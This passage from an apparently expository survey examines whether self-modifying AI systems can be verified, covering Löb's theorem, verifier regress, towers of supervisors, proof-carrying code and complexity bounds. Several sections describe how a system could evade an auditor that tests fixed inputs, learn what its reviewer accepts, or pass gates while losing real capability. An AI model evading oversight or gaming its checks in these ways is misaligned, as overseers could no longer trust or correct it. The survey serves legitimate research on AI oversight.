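This approach eventually runs out of levels. After 100 successors, the agent uses plain PA and cannot approve another agent that uses PA. Starting at an infinite level does not prevent this, because every descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, whereas people usually want a new AI system to be more capable than the old one.

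Another approach is to strengthen a theory step by step by adding statements of its own consistency, but this can fail. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that T + Con(T) can be inconsistent even when T is consistent. For example, let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency because it contains PA. Adding the true statement that T is consistent therefore produces a contradiction.

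To keep adding such statements safely, we need to assume a stronger property called 1-consistency. A 1-consistent theory never proves that a search will succeed when the search would go on forever.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which trust does not have to run out after a fixed number of successors. The first uses an infinite series of theories, in which the nth theory trusts the next only on the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. PA can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n. The condition keeps the series consistent, but the first theory proves that ZF is inconsistent, a claim few mathematicians would accept.

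The second construction adds an unknown whole number k to the theory. If k is above zero, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k − 1. An agent that sees a successor's proof of safety for k steps can therefore conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. From outside the theory, we can take k to be as large as we like, so the agents can continue for any number of steps. But it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent.

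Another possibility is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, would prefer to assume that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" and that the AI becomes powerful within it. The system would then never have to approve a change to the fixed part, but people would have to get that part right at the start.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

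The logician Dan Willard weakened theories of arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applied. His theories treat subtraction and division as basic operations and do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Without that fact, the usual diagonal argument fails. For suitable definitions of proof, such a theory can prove its own consistency and still be consistent.

Theories that prove their own consistency in this way cannot support much of our ordinary reasoning about numbers and programs. An inconsistent theory of this kind would also prove its own consistency, so an auditor cannot use the proof to tell whether the theory is consistent.

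Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, leaves PA as it is and argues that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express consistency. In ordinary terms, PA is consistent if no finite list of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1. Con(PA) is a stronger condition, because PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra "non-standard" numbers, larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Con(PA) must be true of those as well. In some of these structures, a non-standard number satisfies the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1, although it does not correspond to any proof that someone could write down.

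Artemov therefore treats consistency as an infinite list of statements, one for each ordinary number n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. To prove them all, Artemov describes a procedure that takes any derivation d in PA and shows that it does not end in 0 = 1:

1. Find the highest logical complexity of any formula in d.
2. Construct a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can do so for each level of complexity.
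3. Show that every axiom used in d is true by this definition and that every rule of inference preserves truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, d does not end in 0 = 1.

PA can prove that this procedure always produces a correct proof. Artemov calls the procedure, together with PA's proof that it works, a "selector proof", and concludes that PA can verify its own consistency. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) gives an earlier version of the argument. Grobner extends the method to ZF and many other theories.

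Grobner also shows that having such a procedure is not, by itself, evidence of consistency. Another procedure could first check whether d is a proof of 0 = 1. If d is not, the check provides the required proof. If d is, the procedure can use the contradiction to prove anything, including that d is not a proof of 0 = 1. This procedure works even for an inconsistent theory. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the formal proof. Deciding what counts as genuine takes informal judgement, but Artemov replies that choosing a formula to express consistency takes the same kind of judgement.

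Gödel's theorem still rules out selector proofs in which all the separate proofs use one finite set of PA's axioms, since PA could then derive Con(PA). Artemov's procedure avoids this because it needs more axioms for more complex derivations. PA also has no selector proof for the consistency of PA + Con(PA) or any stronger theory.

The result does not remove the Löbian obstacle, although Artemov claims that it removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. A selector proof deals with derivations one at a time, and Artemov stresses that it does not yield the single general statement. An agent could use the method to check any derivation its successor presented, but to approve the successor in advance, the agent needs a general statement about derivations it has not seen. It also needs to know that the successor's conclusions are true, whereas Artemov's procedure shows only that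 they never include 0 = 1.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Real systems can search only for proofs up to some length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that holds for bounded proofs, so this limit does not block the theorem.

Let p(k) be a statement about a whole number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. Suppose T proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

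How fast f must grow depends on how much longer proofs become when one encodes them as numbers. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional for practical proof systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. Writing down k takes about log k digits, so a limit low enough to avoid the theorem would leave little room for proofs that mention k.

Critch's main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 2 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. FairBot can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects.

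Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their limit is large enough. If there were a short proof that they both cooperate, they would find it and cooperate. T can prove this conditional statement, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then gives a proof that they do cooperate. The result is surprising because each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other to make the first move, so one would expect both to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument.

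This does not conflict with the result about peers, because each FairBot proves only what its opponent will do in one game, not that the opponent's theory is consistent.

The same mechanism would be a serious fault in a peer audit. Suppose two auditors each approve an AI system if they find a proof that the other will approve it. If they can search through long enough proofs, both will approve, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Nothing in the argument depends on the system under audit, so they would approve a dangerous one too.

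Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into a similar problem with a rule that permits an action if it is safe or if T proves that the rule permits it. This rule permits every action. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) derives the closely related general fact that T proves every sentence H for which it proves H ↔ □H. So peer auditors must base their approval on evidence about the system itself, not only on each other's approval.

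### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that accepts high probability instead of proof can trust itself more. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) developed logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices for bets on the statements and keeps adjusting them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

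Over time, a logical inductor learns to trust its own later judgement. Conditional on its later self giving a statement more than 90% probability, it gives the statement at least about 90%. It also becomes nearly certain that its theory T has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, even if that length grows quickly over time. But Con(T) covers proofs of every length. If T can neither prove nor refute Con(T), the probability the inductor gives Con(T) settles strictly between 0 and 1.

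These guarantees hold only in the long run, and a user cannot tell from them how long the wait will be. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An auditor of this kind would also give a probability rather than the proof that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

Demski and colleagues use probabilities to study when an agent would want to modify itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. They call a property of an agent "tiling" if the agent has no motive to change it.

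Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. If an agent's rewards depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it makes decisions, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because it could behave the same way unmodified. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since the agent plans everything at once and never has to trust a later decision.

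An agent that decides one situation at a time must trust its later decisions, but its decisions can fail to coordinate. Suppose someone offers an agent a choice between a red and a green button twice, wiping its memory in between and telling it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent could have reason to modify itself. The second theorem assumes that problems like this do not arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

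The third theorem gives the agent a better reason to trust itself. It considers a self-modification that forces one particular later choice:

1. By a fairness assumption, the modification is worth the same as an outwardly identical action followed by that later choice.
2. The agent knows that, without the modification, its usual decision rule would make the later choice.
3. By further assumptions, the agent expects its decision rule to do at least as well as any choice it could force now.
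4. The modification therefore has no advantage.

The agent does not have to predict its later choice, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. But the assumption behind the third step is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also applies only if each modification changes at most one later choice.

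*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about later choices by allowing the agent's estimate to be off by some amount ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. This preference disappears only if the agent's errors shrink to zero as it learns, for all possible self-modifications together.

These theorems use only the agent's own beliefs and goals as their standard. An agent with harmful goals can meet their conditions as well as a harmless one, and would then have no wish to change. A proof of tiling could therefore help an auditor who already had good evidence that an agent's goals were acceptable, but it could not provide that evidence.

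## Why adding more supervisors of equal power leads to a regress

If no group of auditors can vouch for all its own members, adding an outside auditor doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that auditor too. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016, published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017), Yampolskiy treats this infinite regress of verifiers as a basic limit on what anyone can verify.

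In mathematics, a person or program that checks a proof can make a mistake, so a second checker should check the first, a third the second, and so on. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues, who observe that one eventually runs out of checkers, and that all of them could have been wrong. Having a verifier check itself does not solve the problem, because an error could cause it to report that it is correct. The chain usually ends with a single human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is also unverifiable, since an AI system can serve as a verifier.

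The regress is an informal argument about complete certainty, and it applies to a pocket calculator as much as to an AI system. Yampolskiy accepts that probabilistic checks can give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", although extra checkers add little if they all make the same mistakes. In a June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita tries to turn the regress into a theorem about AI systems that modify themselves.

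### Self-modification as an operation on programs

Gumbau Mezquita numbers all programs and represents self-modification by a transition operator, Φ, a computable rule that takes any program's number and returns the number of its next version. Applying Φ repeatedly gives a series of versions, and the question is whether a safe version will have a safe successor.

For example, call a program safe if it returns an even number on input 0. Let Φ be a shift, so that the new version returns on input n what the old version returned on n + 1. A program that returns 0 on input 0 and 1 on every other input is safe, but its next version returns 1 on input 0, so it is unsafe.

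The persistence theorem applies to any Φ that meets three conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

The shift meets all three. For any such Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next change. The proof has four steps:

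1. Call a program stable if it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe.
2. By the first condition, stability depends only on what a program computes, so it is a semantic property.
3. The program that never returns anything is stable, and the safe program with an unsafe successor is not. Stability is therefore non-trivial.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides it.

Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem applied one level up, to the preservation of safety instead of safety itself.

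An unsafe program that stays unsafe counts as stable here, but an auditor cares only whether a program known to be safe will stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can answer this question either. The inference fails on the paper's own example, in which a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and Φ produces a next version that returns an answer either on input 0 alone or on no input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm can answer the auditor's question correctly by always returning "no".

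The claim does hold for the shift. A program can return 0 on input 0 and, on any other input, run some program a on input i and then return 0. This program is safe now, but its next version is safe only if a halts on i. An algorithm that could predict whether the next version is safe for every a and i would solve the halting problem.

### Can a system that keeps changing be certified?

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. By the paper's definition, such a system is narrow AI and no longer general.

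A program that doubles its input is a counterexample. Under the shift, its kth successor returns 2(n + k) on input n. No two versions compute the same function, but they all return an even number on input 0. One line of algebra proves this for the whole infinite series, even though Φ meets all the conditions of the theorem.

Like Rice's theorem, the persistence theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It is a mistake to infer that no particular program can be certified. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the Java compiler as an everyday example. Like the cautious checker, the compiler accepts a program only if it can prove that the program has a certain property, such as that its result will be a piece of text.

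*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful account of what fails. It defines a gate as an automatic procedure that must accept or reject each proposed update. No gate can accept all improvements and nothing else, because someone can write an update that makes the gate's verdict wrong, as the three-line program does. Adding randomness does not help. If a randomised gate were wrong at most a third of the time on every update, a program could run through all its possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would make a perfect gate.

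A gate can't both reject every bad update and accept every real improvement, but it can do either one alone. If it accepts an update only when it comes with a proof of improvement in a sound proof system, it never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A system behind it could therefore keep changing without getting worse by the chosen measure, but with no guarantee that it would keep getting better.

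### Checking again after every change

Another reply is to let the certificate expire with each change to the system and issue a new one. Gumbau Mezquita answers that the safety criterion has to stay fixed, because a criterion that changed along with the system would certify anything. The certificate can change, but no general method can renew it before the modification, when someone has to decide whether to allow it. If the auditor renews it afterwards, the new version is already acting while the check runs. Gumbau Mezquita calls this period the uncertified window, and adds that certifying versions one at a time never certifies future versions.

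The window disappears if each new version has to wait for the auditor's verdict. Since Φ is computable, the auditor can compute the next version's text and examine it before anyone runs it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that waiting makes the system less available and that the repeated check has no general guarantee of being correct.

A developer might accept the delay. The other objection is weaker against a sound auditor that may abstain. When it abstains, the last certified version keeps running, so no uncertified version ever acts and nobody needs a certificate for the whole future. However, the auditor might never approve another update.

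Repeated checking is more dangerous when each check measures only part of what matters. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no deception. With ten tasks, the first version of the system solves all ten, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve, given enough time, has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate correctly registered a higher score each time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

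Small error rates also add up, which was the reason for wanting proofs of safe self-modification. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that reviews an endless series of changes. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting a beneficial change must have an infinite sum, so that the system keeps improving. A gate that always accepts 1% of unsafe changes fails the first condition. If it instead accepted an unsafe nth change with probability 1%/n², the total risk would stay below 1.7%. The auditor would have to keep getting more reliable as long as the system kept changing, and could not do so simply by rejecting nearly everything.

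### The tower of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita then considers a tower. M₀ is the AI system that people want to control, M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. The theorem about the tower assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete and keeps modifying itself in a way that meets the conditions of the persistence theorem. The argument runs as follows:

1. By the persistence theorem, no algorithm can determine in advance whether M₁ will still be a correct supervisor after it changes.
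2. Adding M₂ to certify M₁ does not help, because the same is true of M₂.
3. Every finite tower has a top supervisor that nobody certifies, and every certificate about M₀ depends on it. In an infinite tower, the question does not become decidable at any level.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this argument against scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems. On this view, adding supervisors can make an undetected failure harder to cause, but it only moves the gap in oversight up a level.

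The first step also has a gap. The theorem's conditions are about a safety property P, but its conclusion is about being a correct supervisor, and a supervisor could lose one of these properties and keep the other. The step works if the conditions are about correct supervision from the start, but that requires assuming, among other things, that self-modification turns at least one correct supervisor into an incorrect one.

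The assumption that supervisors modify themselves at all is harder to justify. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be Turing-complete to represent everything M₀ might do. But a Turing-complete system need not rewrite itself. For example, the interpreter for a programming language can run any program while its own code stays the same. If M₁ is frozen, all its versions are identical, so if it is correct, it stays correct. Gumbau Mezquita's result exempts systems that have stopped changing. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 to audit the newer Mythos 5.1, the auditor was a finished model of roughly this kind.

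Freezing an auditor does not correct any errors it already has, and M₀ may change until the auditor can no longer interpret it. Rice's theorem also still applies, so a frozen auditor cannot correctly classify every possible system.

Making each supervisor more powerful than the one below would not be enough either. A supervisor that could look up whether any ordinary program halts could tell which ordinary programs never delete a file. But it could not do this for programs that can look up the same answers, because the halting proof can be repeated for those programs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a theorem of this type to conclude that no oversight protocol of any fixed finite power can certify safety without a time limit. It also finds that safety can be checked efficiently when there is a finite time limit.

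### Too weak to see, too strong to certify

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if the regress ended with a simpler supervisor, one that people can check, that supervisor would miss violations. Suppose an auditor observes a system's behaviour only on a fixed set of inputs. For any input outside the set, Φ can change the system so that it misbehaves on that input and is otherwise the same. The auditor sees no difference between the two versions, so it gives both the same verdict.

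The evadability theorem extends this to auditors that test a different finite set of inputs at each stage. It assumes a "faithful" auditor, one that approves a system whenever everything it observes is correct. Because the test sets are fixed in advance, one can build each stage's version to behave correctly on the inputs the auditor will test and misbehave on all others. The auditor then approves every version, even though all of them are unsafe.

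An auditor weak enough for people to check will have a blind spot that some system can exploit. Removing every blind spot requires making the auditor as expressive as the system it audits, and it then needs a supervisor of its own. Gumbau Mezquita says that no level of strength between these two is safe.

The first half of the dilemma is correct for auditors that only test inputs from a predetermined list. But it has little to do with self-modification, because even a program that never changes can evade an auditor forever if the auditor tests the same inputs at every stage.

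Gumbau Mezquita applies the result to every auditor that finishes in finite time, arguing that no auditor can inspect infinitely many inputs. But an auditor need not inspect inputs. The cautious checker, for example, certified five programs for every possible input without running any of them. The definitions also leave out auditors that check a proof supplied by a stronger system.

They also leave out random testing. The evading system in the evadability theorem misbehaves on every input outside the auditor's list, so a few random tests over a wide range would almost certainly expose it, but they would probably miss a system that misbehaves on a single input.

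Both constructions start from the auditor's list of inputs and build a system around it. They prove that a system that evades the auditor exists, but not that training would produce one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this and says that whether any real system evades its auditor this way is an empirical question.

Moser and colleagues warn that a system that proposes updates may learn to predict what its reviewer will accept, and then aim for acceptance instead of real improvement. Keeping the reviewer's code secret makes this harder, but the system can still learn from which proposals pass. The risk therefore depends on how much the system can find out about its auditor and on whether its training rewards it for getting past the auditor, neither of which the theorems measure.

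### Where the checking ends

In a finite tower of supervisors, the top one has no supervisor above it to certify it. This part of the argument does not depend on self-modification or undecidability, and it applies equally to a frozen model, a proof checker, a person and an AI system that rewrites itself.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes agents by which situations they can tell apart. It argues that even if a chain of ever sharper supervisors must end after finitely many steps, the agents lower down cannot certify the supervisor at the end. An agent may learn that its supervisor can distinguish two cases that look identical to the agent, but it cannot tell whether the supervisor judges them correctly.

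People therefore need some other reason to trust the top supervisor. That supervisor could be a person, and Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human. But the human could still be wrong, as Yampolskiy's regress shows.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes asking where each chain of checks should end, and suggests a definition, an agreed standard, or a small checker for a decidable problem. In measurement, for example, chains of calibration end at agreed units that people have fixed by definition. In the system the paper describes, checks on solutions to equations end at an algebra routine, and checks on a medical judge end at the data for each case.

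Even a chain of machine-checked proofs has a trusted base, the parts that people rely on but the chain does not check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of other programs. People still had to trust the small cores of the proof checkers, the compilers, a few parsers (programs that read in files) and the specifications, which define what counts as correct. Any of these could contain an error, but a person can read a short specification or a small proof checker, unlike a supervisor as complex as the AI system it supervises.

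## The reply that particular systems can be verified even if all systems cannot

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program correctly. Engineers usually want only a proof about one program, which they wrote with that proof in mind. Defenders of AI verification base their first reply on this difference.

### The argument over containment

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether a control procedure could block exactly those actions of a machine that would harm people. Such a procedure would have to predict harm, and they proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The proof uses the same reduction from the halting problem as the one for file deletion, with harming someone in place of deleting a file.

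To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They also dismiss formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. They think this method works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input.

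In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines, so the assumption that the AI can simulate any program need not hold.

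That last point doesn't fit today's AI agents well, since many of them routinely write and run code. But the reply doesn't depend on it. Suppose an interpreter accepts any script, but its language has no delete command and no access to the disk. Nobody can predict in general which scripts will halt, yet none of them will ever delete a file. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues fails in this case because it needs a harmful operation that the computation can trigger, as well as a machine that can run anything.

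The busy beaver problem, their own illustration of how hard inspection can be, has since become evidence for the other side. The problem is to find the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. In 2016, the record for five states was 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the bbchallenge Collaboration (2025) used the proof assistant Coq to prove that this record is the maximum. General methods handled most machines, but a few needed individual proofs. The general problem remains undecidable, and whether some six-state machines halt depends on number-theoretic questions like the Collatz conjecture. Small size alone therefore does not make a program easy to verify, which is why defenders stress design.

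### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. They define alignment by a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Developers would start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations proved to preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them would be aligned.

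They show that halting carries over from a system's parts to the whole. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops, so any finite stack of layers also stops. Acceptable behaviour may not carry over so easily. A program that saves whatever text it receives and a program that runs whatever file it finds may be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone.

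Melo and colleagues also say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs are limited too. Consider a program that, on input n, runs a second, fixed program for n steps and deletes a file if the second program has stopped by then. The first program halts on every input, but certifying that it never deletes a file would mean certifying that the second program never halts. If input length is capped, a checker can try every input, but the time required soon becomes impractical. At a billion inputs a second, trying every 64-bit input, equivalent to eight characters of text, would take about 585 years.

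Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter. The judge function checks each output before release, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, including a trained network nobody understands, because the proof is about the filter, not the model. The guarantee does not cover an agent that calls a model in a loop, since the loop may never end and the judge sees only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, in one of perhaps 32 final states that specialists could examine by hand.

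The filter guarantees only that the judge has approved the answer. If the judge mistakenly approves a harmful answer, the system will release it with a valid proof of alignment attached. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

### Proof-carrying code

A developer can also leave the hard work of finding a proof to whoever supplies the program. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for computers that must run code from strangers. The supplier sends a proof with the program, and the recipient checks the proof before running it.

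Suppose a computer lets a visiting program write to a block of memory with slots 0 to 99, and requires that it never write anywhere else. The program clears the block:

1. Set i to 0.
2. While i < 100, write 0 into slot i and then add 1 to i.

The supplier attaches a loop invariant, which is a claim that i is a whole number from 0 to 100 every time the program reaches the test "i < 100". The recipient's checker turns this claim into three small statements and checks a proof of each.

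| What the checker needs | The fact to prove |
|---|---|
| The claim holds at the start | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100 |
| Each write is allowed | If 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 and i < 100, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 99 |
| The claim still holds after each round | If 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 and i < 100, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ 100 |

All three are true of whole numbers, so the program is safe every time it runs. If the supplier had written "i ≤ 100" in the loop test, the second fact would be false at i = 100 and the checker would reject the program.

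The recipient has to trust only the rule about slots, the parts of the checker that generate the three facts and check their proofs, the hardware, and the assumption that the computer's numbers behave like whole numbers in this range. The check would be just as good if a deceptive AI system supplied the proof, because it doesn't rely on trusting the program, its author or whatever found the invariant. Interactive proofs extend this division of labour to a checker that can query the prover.

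Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI under such a regime could not take safe actions whose proofs are too long for the checker. This is correct, and sound checkers usually have this limitation. How much it restricts the AI depends on the task. For example, proving that a program writes only inside a given block of memory rarely requires a long proof.

### A verified kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows that the method can work on practical software. A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C always behave as an abstract specification requires. Among other things, this means the kernel never crashes and every request to it eventually gets an answer. The proof took about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle and some 20 person-years,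 including work on tools and methods.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the boot code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, so the configurations it covered no longer depend on the compiler being correct. Researchers also proved that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading data without permission. The proof about reading does not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

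seL4 runs other people's programs, including unverified ones, so it is a real counterpart to the interpreter with no delete command. Its proofs show that the kernel limits what any program can do to another program's memory, without predicting what the program will compute. An AI agent running on seL4 would be subject to the same limits, but they would not apply to an email that the agent had permission to send.

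Such proofs are also starting to require less human work. The AI agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* built verified checkers themselves, so 20 person-years is a poor guide to what a similar project would need now. However, reducing the work does not reduce the number of assumptions the proofs depend on, and people still have to decide what to prove.

### Does finite hardware escape the theorems?

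Every real computer is finite, so in principle one could check all its states. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them, such as a railway timetable or a complete record of a program's run. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures. (First-order sentences can refer to all objects or some object, but not to all sets of objects.)

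The proof again uses halting:

1. For any Turing machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete run. It states that the first moment has the right starting state, that each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M halts at some moment.
2. If M halts, its run fits on a finite grid of times and tape positions, so some finite structure makes the sentence true. If M never halts, none does.
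3. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly if M never halts.
4. An algorithm that listed all such truths would eventually confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts. The halting theorem rules this out.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite structure is safe, but argues that an AI needs a guarantee for whatever configuration it modifies itself into next. The search already covers those configurations if the computer's memory is fixed. A machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible memory states, and rewriting its own code only moves it from one of them to another. If the AI might acquire more hardware, an upper limit on the total would still leave a finite number of cases, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no such limit.

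Even then, it rules out only a method that works for all sentences, and people can still prove particular ones. For example, they can prove that every finite queue has a last person without inspecting the infinitely many possible queues one by one.

### How much the worst case costs

Exhaustive search over 2^N states is infeasible for any real computer, so the stronger objection concerns how much computation verification takes. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that it contains problems outside P. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

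Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifying a self-improving agent is PSPACE-hard even in one fixed environment, and concludes that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. This conclusion does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some procedures are slower than polynomial but still sub-exponential. For example, a procedure that takes 2^√n steps on an input of size n is eventually slower than any polynomial, but for n = 400 it takes only about a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps takes about 10^120. Gumbau Mezquita would need a stronger assumption to rule out the faster procedure.

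Because the paper defines "tractable" as polynomial time, the mistake does not affect its "trilemma", the result that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Defenders can accept this result because each method they propose lacks at least one of these properties. Proof-carrying code is not complete, and exhaustive search is not tractable.

Hardness results also describe the worst case over a family of ever larger problems. Gumbau Mezquita uses the example of chess, which is finite but has far too many positions for anyone to search. People can still prove that a particular position contains a forced mate in three. Similarly, an engineer can choose a design that makes a system easier to verify than the worst case.

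### Checking one's own reading of the rules

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, addresses self-audit directly by asking how hard it is for an AI to check that it has read its rules consistently. In Young's model, a rulebook contains n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations of meanings. The AI must determine whether any choice of meanings satisfies every constraint.

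Young illustrates this with three principles:

- "Helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

Doing what users request conflicts with not recording conversations, because good answers need the history. Correcting misconceptions requires the "best interests" reading of "helpful". Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

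For larger rulebooks, the problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to confirm, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to confirm. The proof translates 3-SAT into this problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. In the translation, the variables become ambiguous terms and the conditions become constraints. Since no known method solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, Young proposes as a rule of thumb that an AI that answers a complicated question about its rules within seconds cannot have carried out a complete check.

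The theorem is correct, but the rule of thumb is weak. Twenty ambiguous terms give about a million combinations, which a laptop can check in a moment. Existing 3-SAT programs also solve many industrial problems with huge numbers of variables, because such problems are rarely close to the worst case.

Even the worst case changed in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Researchers had long relied on this hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, and this exponent grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result and notes that Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. A month later, Cook's *An elementary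 refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

*Computational Complexity* warns that the algorithm does not help with every NP-complete problem, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Young's problem avoids this difficulty if each constraint involves only a few terms, because the rulebook is then already a problem of the right kind, with one variable per term. A complete check therefore takes less than exponential time, even in the worst case.

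This makes no difference to anyone running the check. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So Young's NP-completeness result stands and large worst-case rulebooks still can't be checked in practice, but ETH no longer gives a reason to think that checking them must take exponential time.

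Young's problem also has little to do with self-reference, because an outside auditor with the same rulebook would face the same search. Even if an auditor finds a consistent reading, it may not be the intended one. In the example, the developer presumably meant only one of the five acceptable readings.

### A threshold of complexity

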